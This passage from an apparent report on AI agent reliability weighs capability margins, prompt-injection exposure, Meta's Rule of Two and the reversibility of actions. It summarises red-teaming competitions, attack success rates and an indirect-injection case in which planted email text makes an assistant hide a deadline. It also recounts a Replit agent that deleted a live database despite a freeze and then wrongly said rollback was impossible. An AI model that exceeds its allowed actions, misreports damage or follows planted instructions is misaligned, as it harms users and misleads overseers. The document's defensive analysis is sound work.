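If the tasks are all equally demanding, the margin formula predicts a 60% success rate for both agents, so it cannot distinguish them. On METR's tasks, agents are more like the first agent than the formula implies. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if each run were an independent draw at the predicted success rate, the runs would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs. In fact, they did so in 83%. An agent's success therefore depends in large part on features of the task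 other than its length.

Running an agent several times and taking the majority result helps less when the agent tends to fail the same tasks each time. For an agent that succeeds in 80% of runs, a majority of three would be right about 90% of the time if failures were independent, but only 80% of the time if the agent always failed the same fifth of the tasks.

#### How the models did

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline's customers and can change bookings or issue refunds.

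Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero where the developer allowed it, so most of the variation between runs came from other sources, such as rounding differences on busy servers. They also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, changed the format of the tools and data, and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was. A language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

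Reliability rose far less than accuracy over the two years, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, while open-ended tasks allow more ways to fail. They add that other differences between the benchmarks may contribute.

The dimensions did not improve together. Outcome consistency remained low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. They handled failing tools and altered data formats well, yet many still did worse when someone reworded the request. Replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan", for example, would be unlikely to confuse a person who can work around a broken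 database.

Newer models broke fewer rules, and most violations had low or moderate severity. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the operator of deployment B, the refund agent, would fear most.

#### Easy and hard tasks

GAIA sorts its tasks into three levels of difficulty, which allows a more direct test of the third premise. If a larger capability margin makes agents more reliable, they should be more reliable at the easiest level than at the hardest.

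Agents were less reliable on harder tasks in some respects. Most models used resources less steadily, and their confidence predicted success slightly less well. But robustness to changes in wording and conditions showed no systematic relationship with difficulty. Outcome consistency rose with difficulty for some models and fell for others. A rise may only mean that the agent failed the hard tasks every time, which the metric counts as perfectly consistent.

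A larger margin therefore seems to improve some kinds of reliability and have little effect on others. However, GAIA's three levels are a coarse measure of demand, and Rabanser and colleagues did not calculate margins.

#### Whether enough accuracy would solve the problem

High accuracy guarantees a degree of outcome consistency, because an agent that rarely fails has too few failures to score low. An agent with an average success rate of 95% cannot score below 0.81 on this metric, and one with 99% cannot score below 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues describe their four dimensions of reliability as independent of raw capability, which is too strong for outcome consistency.

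The argument that high enough accuracy removes the problem is weaker for robustness. A benchmark measures accuracy with one wording and one set of tools, so an agent could score 99% on it and still fail much more often when customers phrase requests their own way. The accuracy would have to hold across all the wordings and conditions the agent will meet at work, and no operator can test them all.

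The study is also limited by its use of a single scaffold for each benchmark, since another might have produced a different profile. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, which left only 26 usable. Excluding the flawed tasks made the agents look markedly better at judging their own success. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong, so an operator building a test should check the expected answers before attributing a poor result to the agent.

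### Measured ability and delivered work

A margin describes what an agent can do, but the agent may do less in practice. Rabanser and colleagues note that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation and that a New York City government chatbot gave illegal business advice, although both had seemed capable in internal assessments.

High scores on general tests also do not guarantee acceptable work in a particular office. Hong found six models below Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index.

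### Narrower scope, repeated tests and deferral

Rabanser and colleagues point out that a less capable agent can be highly reliable within a narrow range of work, so an operator doesn't have to wait for a model that never fails. Narrowing the scope helps partly by removing the hardest tasks, which increases the agent's smallest capability margin. It also makes the remaining jobs more alike, so past results are better evidence about the next job. An agent that only changes delivery addresses may have no larger a margin than one that answers any simple question, but the operator can test it on most of the cases it will meet.

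Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim has no clear meaning without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. The definition of failure has to cover unacceptable methods as well as wrong results. For example, a refund agent that pays the right amount after reading another customer's file has failed, although a test of outcomes alone would count it as a success.

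#### Testing the actual task

Reliability depends so much on the particular task that running the agent repeatedly on copies of its real work gives better evidence than a margin calculated from a general scale. If every test succeeds, an operator needs 29 independent tests to be 95% confident that the success rate is above 90%. The same confidence takes 59 tests for a success rate above 95% and 299 for one above 99%. Each failure increases the number needed.

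Running one job 299 times does not meet this requirement. An agent that gets nearly the same result every time would pass or fail nearly all 299 runs, and the operator would learn about only one job. The operator needs many different jobs to estimate the success rate, and a few repetitions of each to see whether failures are confined to certain jobs or could happen on any of them. Rewording some of the requests would test for the weakness that Rabanser and colleagues found in many models.

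Test results may also stop applying when an agent's configuration changes, so Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. Running 299 tests on each new version of an agent that changes every month could be expensive, which is another reason to keep its scope narrow.

Once an agent is deployed, its operator should record how many jobs it does as well as how many it gets wrong. Five failures in a month could be excellent or terrible, depending on whether the agent handled fifty thousand enquiries or fifty. Pan and colleagues find that operators rarely record the number of jobs, so readers can seldom calculate a failure rate from published accounts of incidents.

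#### Deferring when confidence is low

An agent can also hand over tasks it is likely to get wrong. Pan and colleagues consider a system's behaviour reliable if it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and either abstains or refers the matter to a person. The usual scoring rules treat both responses as failures, so an agent chosen for its benchmark score may be one that guesses.

Sending an agent's least confident answers to a person raises its success rate on the rest only if its confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. Suppose an agent gets 900 of 1,000 enquiries right and reports 90% confidence in each answer. Its confidence matches its success rate, but the operator cannot use it to decide which enquiries to check. If the operator sent 150 of them to a person at random, they would include about 15 of the 100 errors, and the agent would still be right on 90% of the rest. If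 the agent's confidence were lower when it was wrong, the 150 least confident answers might include 80 of the errors. That would leave 20 errors in the other 850, a success rate of nearly 98%.

Engineers call the first property calibration and the second discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Deferral therefore looks more promising for structured work such as B's refunds than for open-ended research. A well-calibrated agent can still be bad at choosing what to hand over, so an operator should ask for both measures.

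The timing of a confidence rating also matters. In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, the agents rated their confidence after finishing the task. That is early enough for a draft, which someone can still discard. But if deployment C's coding agent reports its doubts only after altering the live database, the customers' records have already changed. That agent would have to estimate its confidence before acting, which the study did not test.

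### Reliability in deployment A

A member of staff checks each draft from the archive assistant (deployment A) before sending it, which changes how reliable the agent needs to be. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They believe human review is why coding assistants have spread so widely despite their mistakes.

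Suppose a new employee would need about three hours for a typical enquiry. With GPT-5's slope, the agent would need a 50% horizon of 44 hours to get 90% of the drafts right and 840 hours to get 99% right. Accepting 90% with a reader, rather than requiring 99% without one, therefore reduces the required horizon by a factor of 19. These figures are only a rough guide, because a horizon measured on software tasks may not apply to archives.

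The reader may catch a smaller share of errors as the agent improves. In an invented example, an agent drafts 100 replies a week and gets 10 wrong, and the reader catches 8, so 2 reach the public. A better agent gets only 2 wrong, but the reader, who now rarely sees an error, catches just 1. The agent makes a fifth as many mistakes, but the number that reach the public has only halved. Pan and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily, among the human conditions that contribute to failures. They also describe a report Deloitte Australia wrote for the government, which contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently produced by AI. Checking the references before publication would have found both.

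Omissions are harder to spot than made-up references, which are at least visible in the draft. An archive agent can quote a contract but miss a 1994 letter that amended it. The draft would look complete and every quotation would be accurate. To find the omission, the reader would have to repeat the search, which might take as long as answering the enquiry without the agent.

The operator can look for omissions before the agent starts work. One test is to take 60 past enquiries with known answers, run each five times with different wording, and compare the letters the agent opens. If it finds the 1994 amendment in only three of the five runs, its search is unreliable, even if the draft the reader sees is correct. The agent could also attach to each draft a list of its searches and the files it opened, so that an experienced archivist could spot a missing series of letters without repeating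 all the work.

The agent's own confidence is a weaker safeguard here. Searching an archive is more like GAIA's open-ended research than τ-bench's customer service, and on GAIA newer models were no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures. The reader should check confident drafts as carefully as doubtful ones, at least until the operator's own records show that the doubtful drafts contain more errors.

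If the operator later let the agent send its own replies to save staff time, all 10 of the week's wrong drafts would go out. The agent's margin would be the same, but a 90% success rate would no longer be good enough.

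## Adversarial exposure

The tests of ability and reliability described so far mostly assume that nobody is trying to make the agent fail. A customer might accidentally send a confusing email to deployment B, the refund agent, but a fraudster might search for the words that will confuse it most. Adversarial exposure is the extent to which people who want an agent to misbehave can influence what it reads or does. The proposal's fourth premise is that the capability margin still predicts success under this kind of pressure.

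The margin formula treats a task's demand level as fixed before the agent starts work. But an attacker can try inputs until one works, and so partly controls how hard the task is. Suppose an agent correctly handles 9,999 of 10,000 wordings of a refund request. Its average success rate is 99.99%, but a fraudster who finds the remaining wording can use it repeatedly.

### Success over repeated attempts

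If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attack attempt independently has a probability *p* = 1% of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% over 10 attempts, 63% over 100 and 99% over 500. Keeping that chance below 1% over 100 attempts would require *p* to be about 0.01%. If the margin formula applies to attacks, which is uncertain, this would take twice the margin needed for a 99% success rate.

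Real attack attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the single-attempt rate would imply 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Some attacks probably failed almost every time, while others worked within a few attempts. An operator should therefore ask for a success rate measured over many attempts, not one calculated from a single attempt. The calculation can also underestimate the risk, because a human attacker learns from each failure.

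### How outside text reaches an agent

The main attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one sequence of text. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) points out that nothing in that sequence marks which parts are the developer's instructions and which are data.

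An attacker can attack an agent directly, by talking to it, or indirectly, by planting text where the agent will find it while working for someone else, such as in an email, a web page, a product review, an advertisement or a comment in source code. The planted text may also persist. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their routes included Anthropic's Chrome extension and memory poisoning, which corrupts the notes an agent keeps for later use.

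Users may not notice that their agent has been attacked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. A log of the agent's actions would show what happened, but such logs are usually too long for anyone to read.

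### The 2025 red-teaming competition

The largest early test of agents under attack was a public competition that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their rules (red-teaming). The agents ran on 22 models, whose names the organisers hid, and worked in 44 simulated settings with tools and explicit policies. In one setting, a medical clerk's assistant had access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to get it to disclose another patient's records.

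Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model broke its rules in every kind of test. The table gives success rates per user session, which are higher, presumably because a session can include several attempts.

| Violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
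| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All violations | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Prohibited actions matter most to an operator. Indirect attacks produced them almost nine times as often as direct ones did, so an agent that refuses a customer's direct attack may still follow a malicious instruction in a document.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With one attack per rule, the models broke between 20% and 60% of the rules tested, and with ten, the figure approached 100% for most models. Because people had already refined these attacks, the results reflect the threat from a determined attacker more than from a casual one.

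A count of successful attacks overstates the number of separate weaknesses. In the later competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, one attack template worked with small changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times.

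### Whether more capable models are harder to attack

Buying a more capable agent does not reliably improve robustness to attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* compared models' vulnerability with their scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be somewhat harder to attack, but there were many exceptions. o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability and very different robustness, and GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust. Longer reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

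Dziemian and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13 newer models and found a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success, which was not statistically significant. With so few models, this is weak evidence either way, since the data fit any correlation from about −0.7 to about 0.3. Among the Claude 4.5 models, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable ones: 0.5% of the time against Opus, 1.0% against Sonnet and 1.3% against Haiku. But attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, though the two had nearly the same GPQA score. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

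Models have become far more robust since then, though not steadily or in every respect. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark but ranked between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use tests. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, is Anthropic's most robust model on the benchmark for indirect attacks, but it is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. A test of hidden instructions alone would miss this weakness, which a fraudster could exploit by writing to deployment B that a manager has already approved the refund.

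### Attack success in different environments

Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition that Gray Swan held in late 2025, in which participants attacked three kinds of AI agent. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, most attacks had to both cause the harmful action and conceal it from the user. The success rate was 4.82% against agents that call tools, 3.13% against computer-use agents (which operate a screen with mouse and keyboard), and 2.51% against coding agents. This order does not hold for every model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were both more vulnerable in computer use than in tool use.

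Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. They had the unusual advantage of seeing the agent's conversation before writing their text. But each attack had only one turn, while a real attacker might write again after seeing the agent's reply.

System cards, which developers publish alongside new models, give more recent figures. The table below combines results from Anthropic's system cards, as reported by VentureBeat (Claude Opus 4.6), hugobowne's *Prompt Injection Robustness* (Mythos Preview) and TechFeed (Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

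| Model | Environment | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% over 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% over 200 (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Mythos Preview | Computer use | 0.43% | Not given |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, tools and computer use together | 0.5% | 5.5% over 15 |
| Opus 5 | Coding, tools and computer use together | 0.2% | 2.0% over 15 |

The first two rows show how much the environment can matter. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but when it used a graphical interface, an attacker who kept trying usually succeeded. An operator who read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the model use a desktop.

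Browser agents used to be even more vulnerable. Anthropic explains that attackers can exploit a browser agent's ability to follow links, fill in forms and download files. Without extra safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in about 80% of 148 browser tests; safeguards reduced this to 7%. Attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded in one of the 148 tests without safeguards and none with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Those scenarios are not a random sample of real attacks, since next year's attackers will look for whatever the test left out. Even if they were, zero successes in 129 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 2.3%.

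Results from different cards are hard to compare. Digital Applied (2026) cites a coding test in which attacks succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Fable 5. The older Opus 4.6 had a rate of zero, but the increase is more likely due to Anthropic using stronger attacks than to Opus 4.8 being more vulnerable. TechFeed reports that Anthropic had also dropped the benchmark built from the 2025 competition because its models had nearly reached the top score.

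Tests from outside the large developers are less encouraging. *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs when a language model judged the results, and 15.4% when fixed checks did. Its models include old, small ones such as GPT-4o-mini, so the average is weak evidence about the best agents, though it matters to an operator who picks a cheap model for routine email. Attacks also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 77.5% to 62.6%.

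Gray Swan now repeats its competition with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Repetition is necessary because a fixed list of attacks goes out of date quickly. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a vulnerable model, worked on Opus 4.5, but the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. An operator who tests an agent only with old attacks that worked on weak models may learn very little about its security.

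### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) grades exposure without measuring attack success at all. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta would allow an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state (alter something outside itself) or communicate externally.

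A new session begins when the agent restarts with an empty context window. If a job requires all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check should supervise it.

The reasoning is clearest for data theft. Suppose a spam email tells an assistant to forward the contents of its user's inbox to a stranger. The theft requires the assistant to read the spam, have access to the inbox and be able to send email. Removing any of the three prevents the theft, even if the assistant could still be fooled. The operator could let the assistant read only email from trusted senders, run it where there is no private data, or require a person to approve each outgoing message.

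#### The rule applied to the three deployments

| | A: archive assistant | B: refund agent | C: coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Yes: enquiries and old letters from outsiders | Yes: email from anyone | Yes: the open internet |
| Sensitive access | Yes: other clients' files | Yes: customers' orders | Yes: the live database |
| Changes state or communicates | No: staff send every reply | Yes: refunds and replies | Yes: commands and web requests |
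| Outcome | Permitted | Needs supervision or redesign | Needs supervision or redesign |

Neither deployment A nor deployment B was clearly more complex than the other, but the rule separates them because A's agent cannot send anything. If the operator later let the agent send its own replies, it would have all three properties, even though the difficulty of its work would not have changed.

B's operator would lose most of the benefit of automation if a clerk had to approve each refund. Meta also allows another "reliable means of validation", which could be ordinary software that checks that the order exists, that nobody has refunded it before, and that the money goes back to the card that paid. The software could also restrict the agent to the records of the customer it is serving. A fraudster who fooled the agent could then get an undeserved refund on a real purchase, but not someone else's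 money or address.

C closely resembles one of Meta's examples, a coding agent with access to production systems. Meta lets that agent keep its access and make changes, but filters what it reads by author. C's agent can use the open internet, so its operator would have to remove its internet access or split the work between sessions.

Dividing the work safely is hard. Meta suggests that an agent could browse the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems in the same session. This would stop C's agent from leaking customer records, but planted text could still make the agent delete them unless the agent also lost permission to change the database. Separate sessions have a similar weakness if the browsing agent hands over notes, since they may contain the attacker's text.

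#### Criticisms and replies

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that accompanies the rule and labels any combination of two properties "Safe". That label is too strong, because an attacker could still get a false statement into one of A's drafts, and a web agent with no private data could still send spam. Meta is more careful in its own text, saying that the rule does not cover spam, the agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers, and that operators still need other defences.

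Evoke Security (2025) objects that human approval "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a warning without thinking. Attacks that conceal themselves make this worse, because the agent's account of what it did may be false. A clerk who approves B's refunds should therefore see the order record itself, not just the agent's summary. That removes one way to mislead the clerk, but a bored clerk may still approve refunds without thinking.

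What counts as trustworthy is also unclear. In Meta's example, email from close friends is trusted, but a friend may forward a stranger's message or lose control of an account. In C, a customer's bug report is still a stranger's text even after someone copies it into the company's system. An operator has to trace where text came from, which is harder than checking where it is stored.

The yes-or-no questions don't measure how serious an action is. A $10 refund and the deletion of a customer database both count as changing state, though the second may be irreversible. The rule's defenders could reply that yes-or-no answers are easy to check from an agent's configuration, without arguing about scores. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) welcomes the rule as a hard boundary, in contrast to developers' claims that they can fix prompt injection.

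Opus 5's results, by contrast, suggest that Meta's rule may already be too strict for the best models. Meta wrote the rule as a stopgap. But a developer's tests of its own model are weak evidence for dropping it, especially since, according to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### A separate limit on access

Robustness could have its own scale and minimum, like Eide and Holt's critical dimensions for healthcare robots. Adding adversarial exposure to a general complexity score would be a mistake, because an agent's surplus coding ability could then offset weak resistance to planted instructions.

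Even on a separate scale, adversarial exposure has no fixed demand level. The pressure on B's agent depends on how many people try to defraud it and how hard they try, which may change overnight if one of them posts a working method online. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt, 500 independent emails would give a fraudster a 63% chance of success, and emails cost almost nothing to send. The real figure could be lower, as it was for Opus 4.5, or higher if the fraudster improves with practice, and the operator can't determine which from the refund task itself.

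A limit on access does not depend on this estimate. Hong and colleagues argue that a cautious business needs to know whether it can rule out certain actions even under attack, rather than how an agent usually behaves. They found that ordinary software could enforce 74% of the rules in three benchmarks for specialised agents, nearly always with simple checks on the agent's tool calls. These checks did not reduce the share of tasks that agents completed, and sometimes raised it. By comparison, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 on one benchmark reduced the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%, a large improvement that does not guarantee compliance.

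According to Penligent, OpenAI similarly advised developers in March 2026 to design systems so that a successful manipulation has limited impact. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. For C, this means giving the agent a credential that lets it read the order table but not delete it, whatever its scores.

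Checks of this kind are easier to write for B, which has four tools, than for C, whose command line can run almost any program. They also leave about a quarter of the rules in the benchmarks to the model's judgment, and measured attack success rates are useful for those rules. Once B's operator has set limits on what the agent can reach, a model against which 2% of attackers succeed after 15 attempts is a better choice than one against which 5.5% succeed, even if the second writes slightly better emails.

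## Reversibility and the cost of failure

Limits on access reduce what a mistaken or manipulated agent can do, but some failures will still occur. The proposal's fifth premise is that the harm from those failures is bounded. That depends largely on reversibility, meaning whether someone can undo an action's effects and how difficult or expensive that would be.

Whether an agent's action can be reversed depends on both the action and its environment. Deleting a file from a folder with nightly backups loses at most a day's edits, while the same command on the only copy destroys it. A bank can stop a payment during a cancellation window but usually not afterwards. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) instead treats reversibility as a property of the action alone. It states that "agent actions are irreversible" and gives deleting a file, sending an email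 and making a payment as examples.

Whether a mistake can be reversed also depends on how soon someone notices it. Suppose a backup system keeps the last seven nightly copies, and an agent overwrites a column of customer addresses. On the third day, several copies still contain the right addresses, but after eight days none do.

Some effects fall between reversible and irreversible. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) adds a middle category, compensatable, for effects that a further action can offset. For example, a refund offsets a double charge, but it may not cover the overdraft fee that the charge caused.

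### Twelve classes of action

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, sort what a bank's agent can do into twelve classes, as part of a wider scheme for describing deployments. The first three columns below follow their draft. The last column lists circumstances that could make the grade too lenient or too strict.

| Class | Examples | Reversibility | What could change the grade |
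|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Query transactions, read case files | Not applicable | The agent shows a record to the wrong person |
| 2. Analyse | Score, simulate | Not applicable | Another program acts on the score at once |
| 3. Draft for a person | Emails, memos, code | Fully reversible | The person sends it unread |
| 4. Recommend or route | Escalations, priorities | Fully reversible | An urgent case waits in the wrong queue |
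| 5. Write internally | Case notes, tickets | Reversible | The system keeps no earlier version |
| 6. Commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible | The merge triggers an automatic release |
| 7. Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse | The mail system delays sending by ten minutes |
| 8. Make a bounded transaction | Block a card, trade within a cancellation window | Partially reversible | The window closes before anyone notices |
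| 9. Move funds | Release a wire, settle | Irreversible | Both accounts belong to the same firm |
| 10. File with a regulator | Suspicious-activity reports, returns | Irreversible, with legal effect | The regulator accepts corrections |
| 11. Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy to production | Irreversible and risk-amplifying | A tested rollback restores the old version |
| 12. Delegate | Create sub-agents, grant credentials | Amplifying | The credential expires within minutes |

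The classes are not ranked strictly by reversibility, because Hsu and colleagues also consider consequences. Notifying a customer is hard to reverse but ranks below blocking a card, which is partially reversible.

Reading is the hardest case because it leaves no change to undo, yet a medical record can't be made private again once a stranger has seen it. A footnote to the draft sets aside data leaks and theft through security flaws. An agent may be able to leak data without a tool for sending messages. When it fetches a web page, the site's owner receives the address it requested, and an attacker could trick the agent into putting a customer's details in that address. Hsu and colleagues partly deal with this by rating data sensitivity separately, and they acknowledge that sensitive data can make a read-only deployment much riskier.

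A draft is fully reversible only until someone sends it. If a clerk approves drafted wire transfers without checking them, the assistant is in effect making the payments. Hsu and colleagues grade drafting as fully reversible, but they still regard an assistant that drafts wire transfers for one-click approval as riskier than an autonomous agent that only reads.

None of their examples is a deletion, so deleting a customer's record might count as an internal write, which is reversible, or as a change to infrastructure, which is not. The right grade depends on whether the record can be restored from a backup.

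Some irreversible actions also do less harm than reversible ones. The refunds in deployment B move funds, but a wrongful $20 refund costs only $20. A blocked card can be unblocked in seconds, but by then its owner may have spent a night abroad without money for a hotel. The classes are a good starting point for questions about each tool, and Hsu and colleagues record a separate reversibility rating for each deployment. The operator still has to estimate how much harm each failure would do to decide how reliable the agent must be.

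### How cost sets the required margin

If an agent takes *n* actions a day, fails at a rate *f*, and each failure costs *c*, the expected daily loss is

*L* = *n* × *f* × *c*

With 1,000 actions a day, a 1% failure rate and a $20 repair, the loss is $200 a day. If each failure costs $50,000 instead, the same agent loses $500,000 a day. Keeping the loss at $200 requires

*f* = *L* / (*n* × *c*) = 200 / (1,000 × 50,000) = 0.000004

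or 4 failures per million actions. In the logistic model, a success rate of 99% takes a margin of 4.6/*a*, where *a* is the slope of the curve, and a success rate of 99.9996% takes 12.4/*a*, which is 2.7 times as much.

The margin is on a logarithmic scale, so it is larger than it may sound. With the slope implied by GPT-5's published time horizons, GPT-5 would be this reliable only on tasks that take a person about two milliseconds or less, and no such tasks exist. If agents also have a ceiling on reliability, like the 99.5% that METR tried in its model, no margin would be enough.

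Making failures cheaper has the same effect on the expected loss as making them rarer. Each tenfold cut in the cost of a failure reduces the required margin by 2.3/*a*. An operator can often set up a backup in an afternoon, and one that turns a $50,000 loss into a $20 repair reduces the required margin by 7.8/*a*, more than the entire margin for 99% success.

Two agents with the same expected loss may not be equally acceptable. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day and has four failures per million actions fails about once every 250 days. If each failure loses $50,000, the average loss is $200 a day, the same as for an agent that loses $200 every day. A large bank might not care which agent it uses, but a small shop might not survive a $50,000 loss.

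A single failure rate is also misleading when some failures cost much more than others. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 1% of its actions need a $20 repair, and one in 100,000 causes a $50,000 loss. The expensive failures are about one in a thousand of all failures, but they cost an average of $500 a day, compared with $200 for the rest. Standard severity scores can hide this difference. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so their worst category counts four times as much as their mildest, while the $50,000 loss is 2,500 times the $20 repair.

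### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent could still alter the live data.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. In one message it wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds." Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data, as he explained in a post that LatestLY reproduced. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company also had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

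A rollback on Replit discards all changes made after the chosen checkpoint, including changes to the database, according to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack. Anything entered between the last checkpoint and the deletion would be lost unless another copy existed. In a busy order database such as deployment C's, an hour of lost entries could be hundreds of orders.

The deletion was mostly reversible, but Lemkin nearly treated it as permanent because he believed the agent. He told Fortune that he would have challenged its account had he known what he later learned. Operators should therefore use the documentation and a trial run to find out, before any incident, what the system can restore, rather than rely on the agent that caused the damage.

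Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separating the databases doesn't change the agent, but the same mistaken command would then delete test data, which is easy to replace.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest published count. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents through its public API, and Claude classified each one using the instructions and conversation that preceded it. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Anthropic warns that Claude often saw human involvement where there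 was none.

The 0.8% is a share of calls, not of jobs. If a job took 50 calls, and each independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of jobs would include at least one irreversible action. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the real share of jobs could be quite different. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to long software jobs with repeated file edits, and software engineering made up nearly half the sample.

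Claude also had limited information about the environment. A conversation may show that an agent deleted a table, but it seldom shows whether the company has a backup or whether the table was simulated. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where possible, but privacy rules prevented it from inspecting customers' data. The figure is decent evidence that most agent actions in early 2026 were routine, but it is little help in estimating how much damage the irreversible ones could do.

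Anthropic's risk scores support the concern about reading. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude gave an average of 4.4 to a group of calls that retrieved and displayed patients' medical records, and 2.2 to a group that traded cryptocurrency autonomously. (Some of the trades may have been simulated.)

The study also found that people supervise Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching and interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise reversible work, but it can't undo an irreversible action the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

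### Recognising an irreversible step

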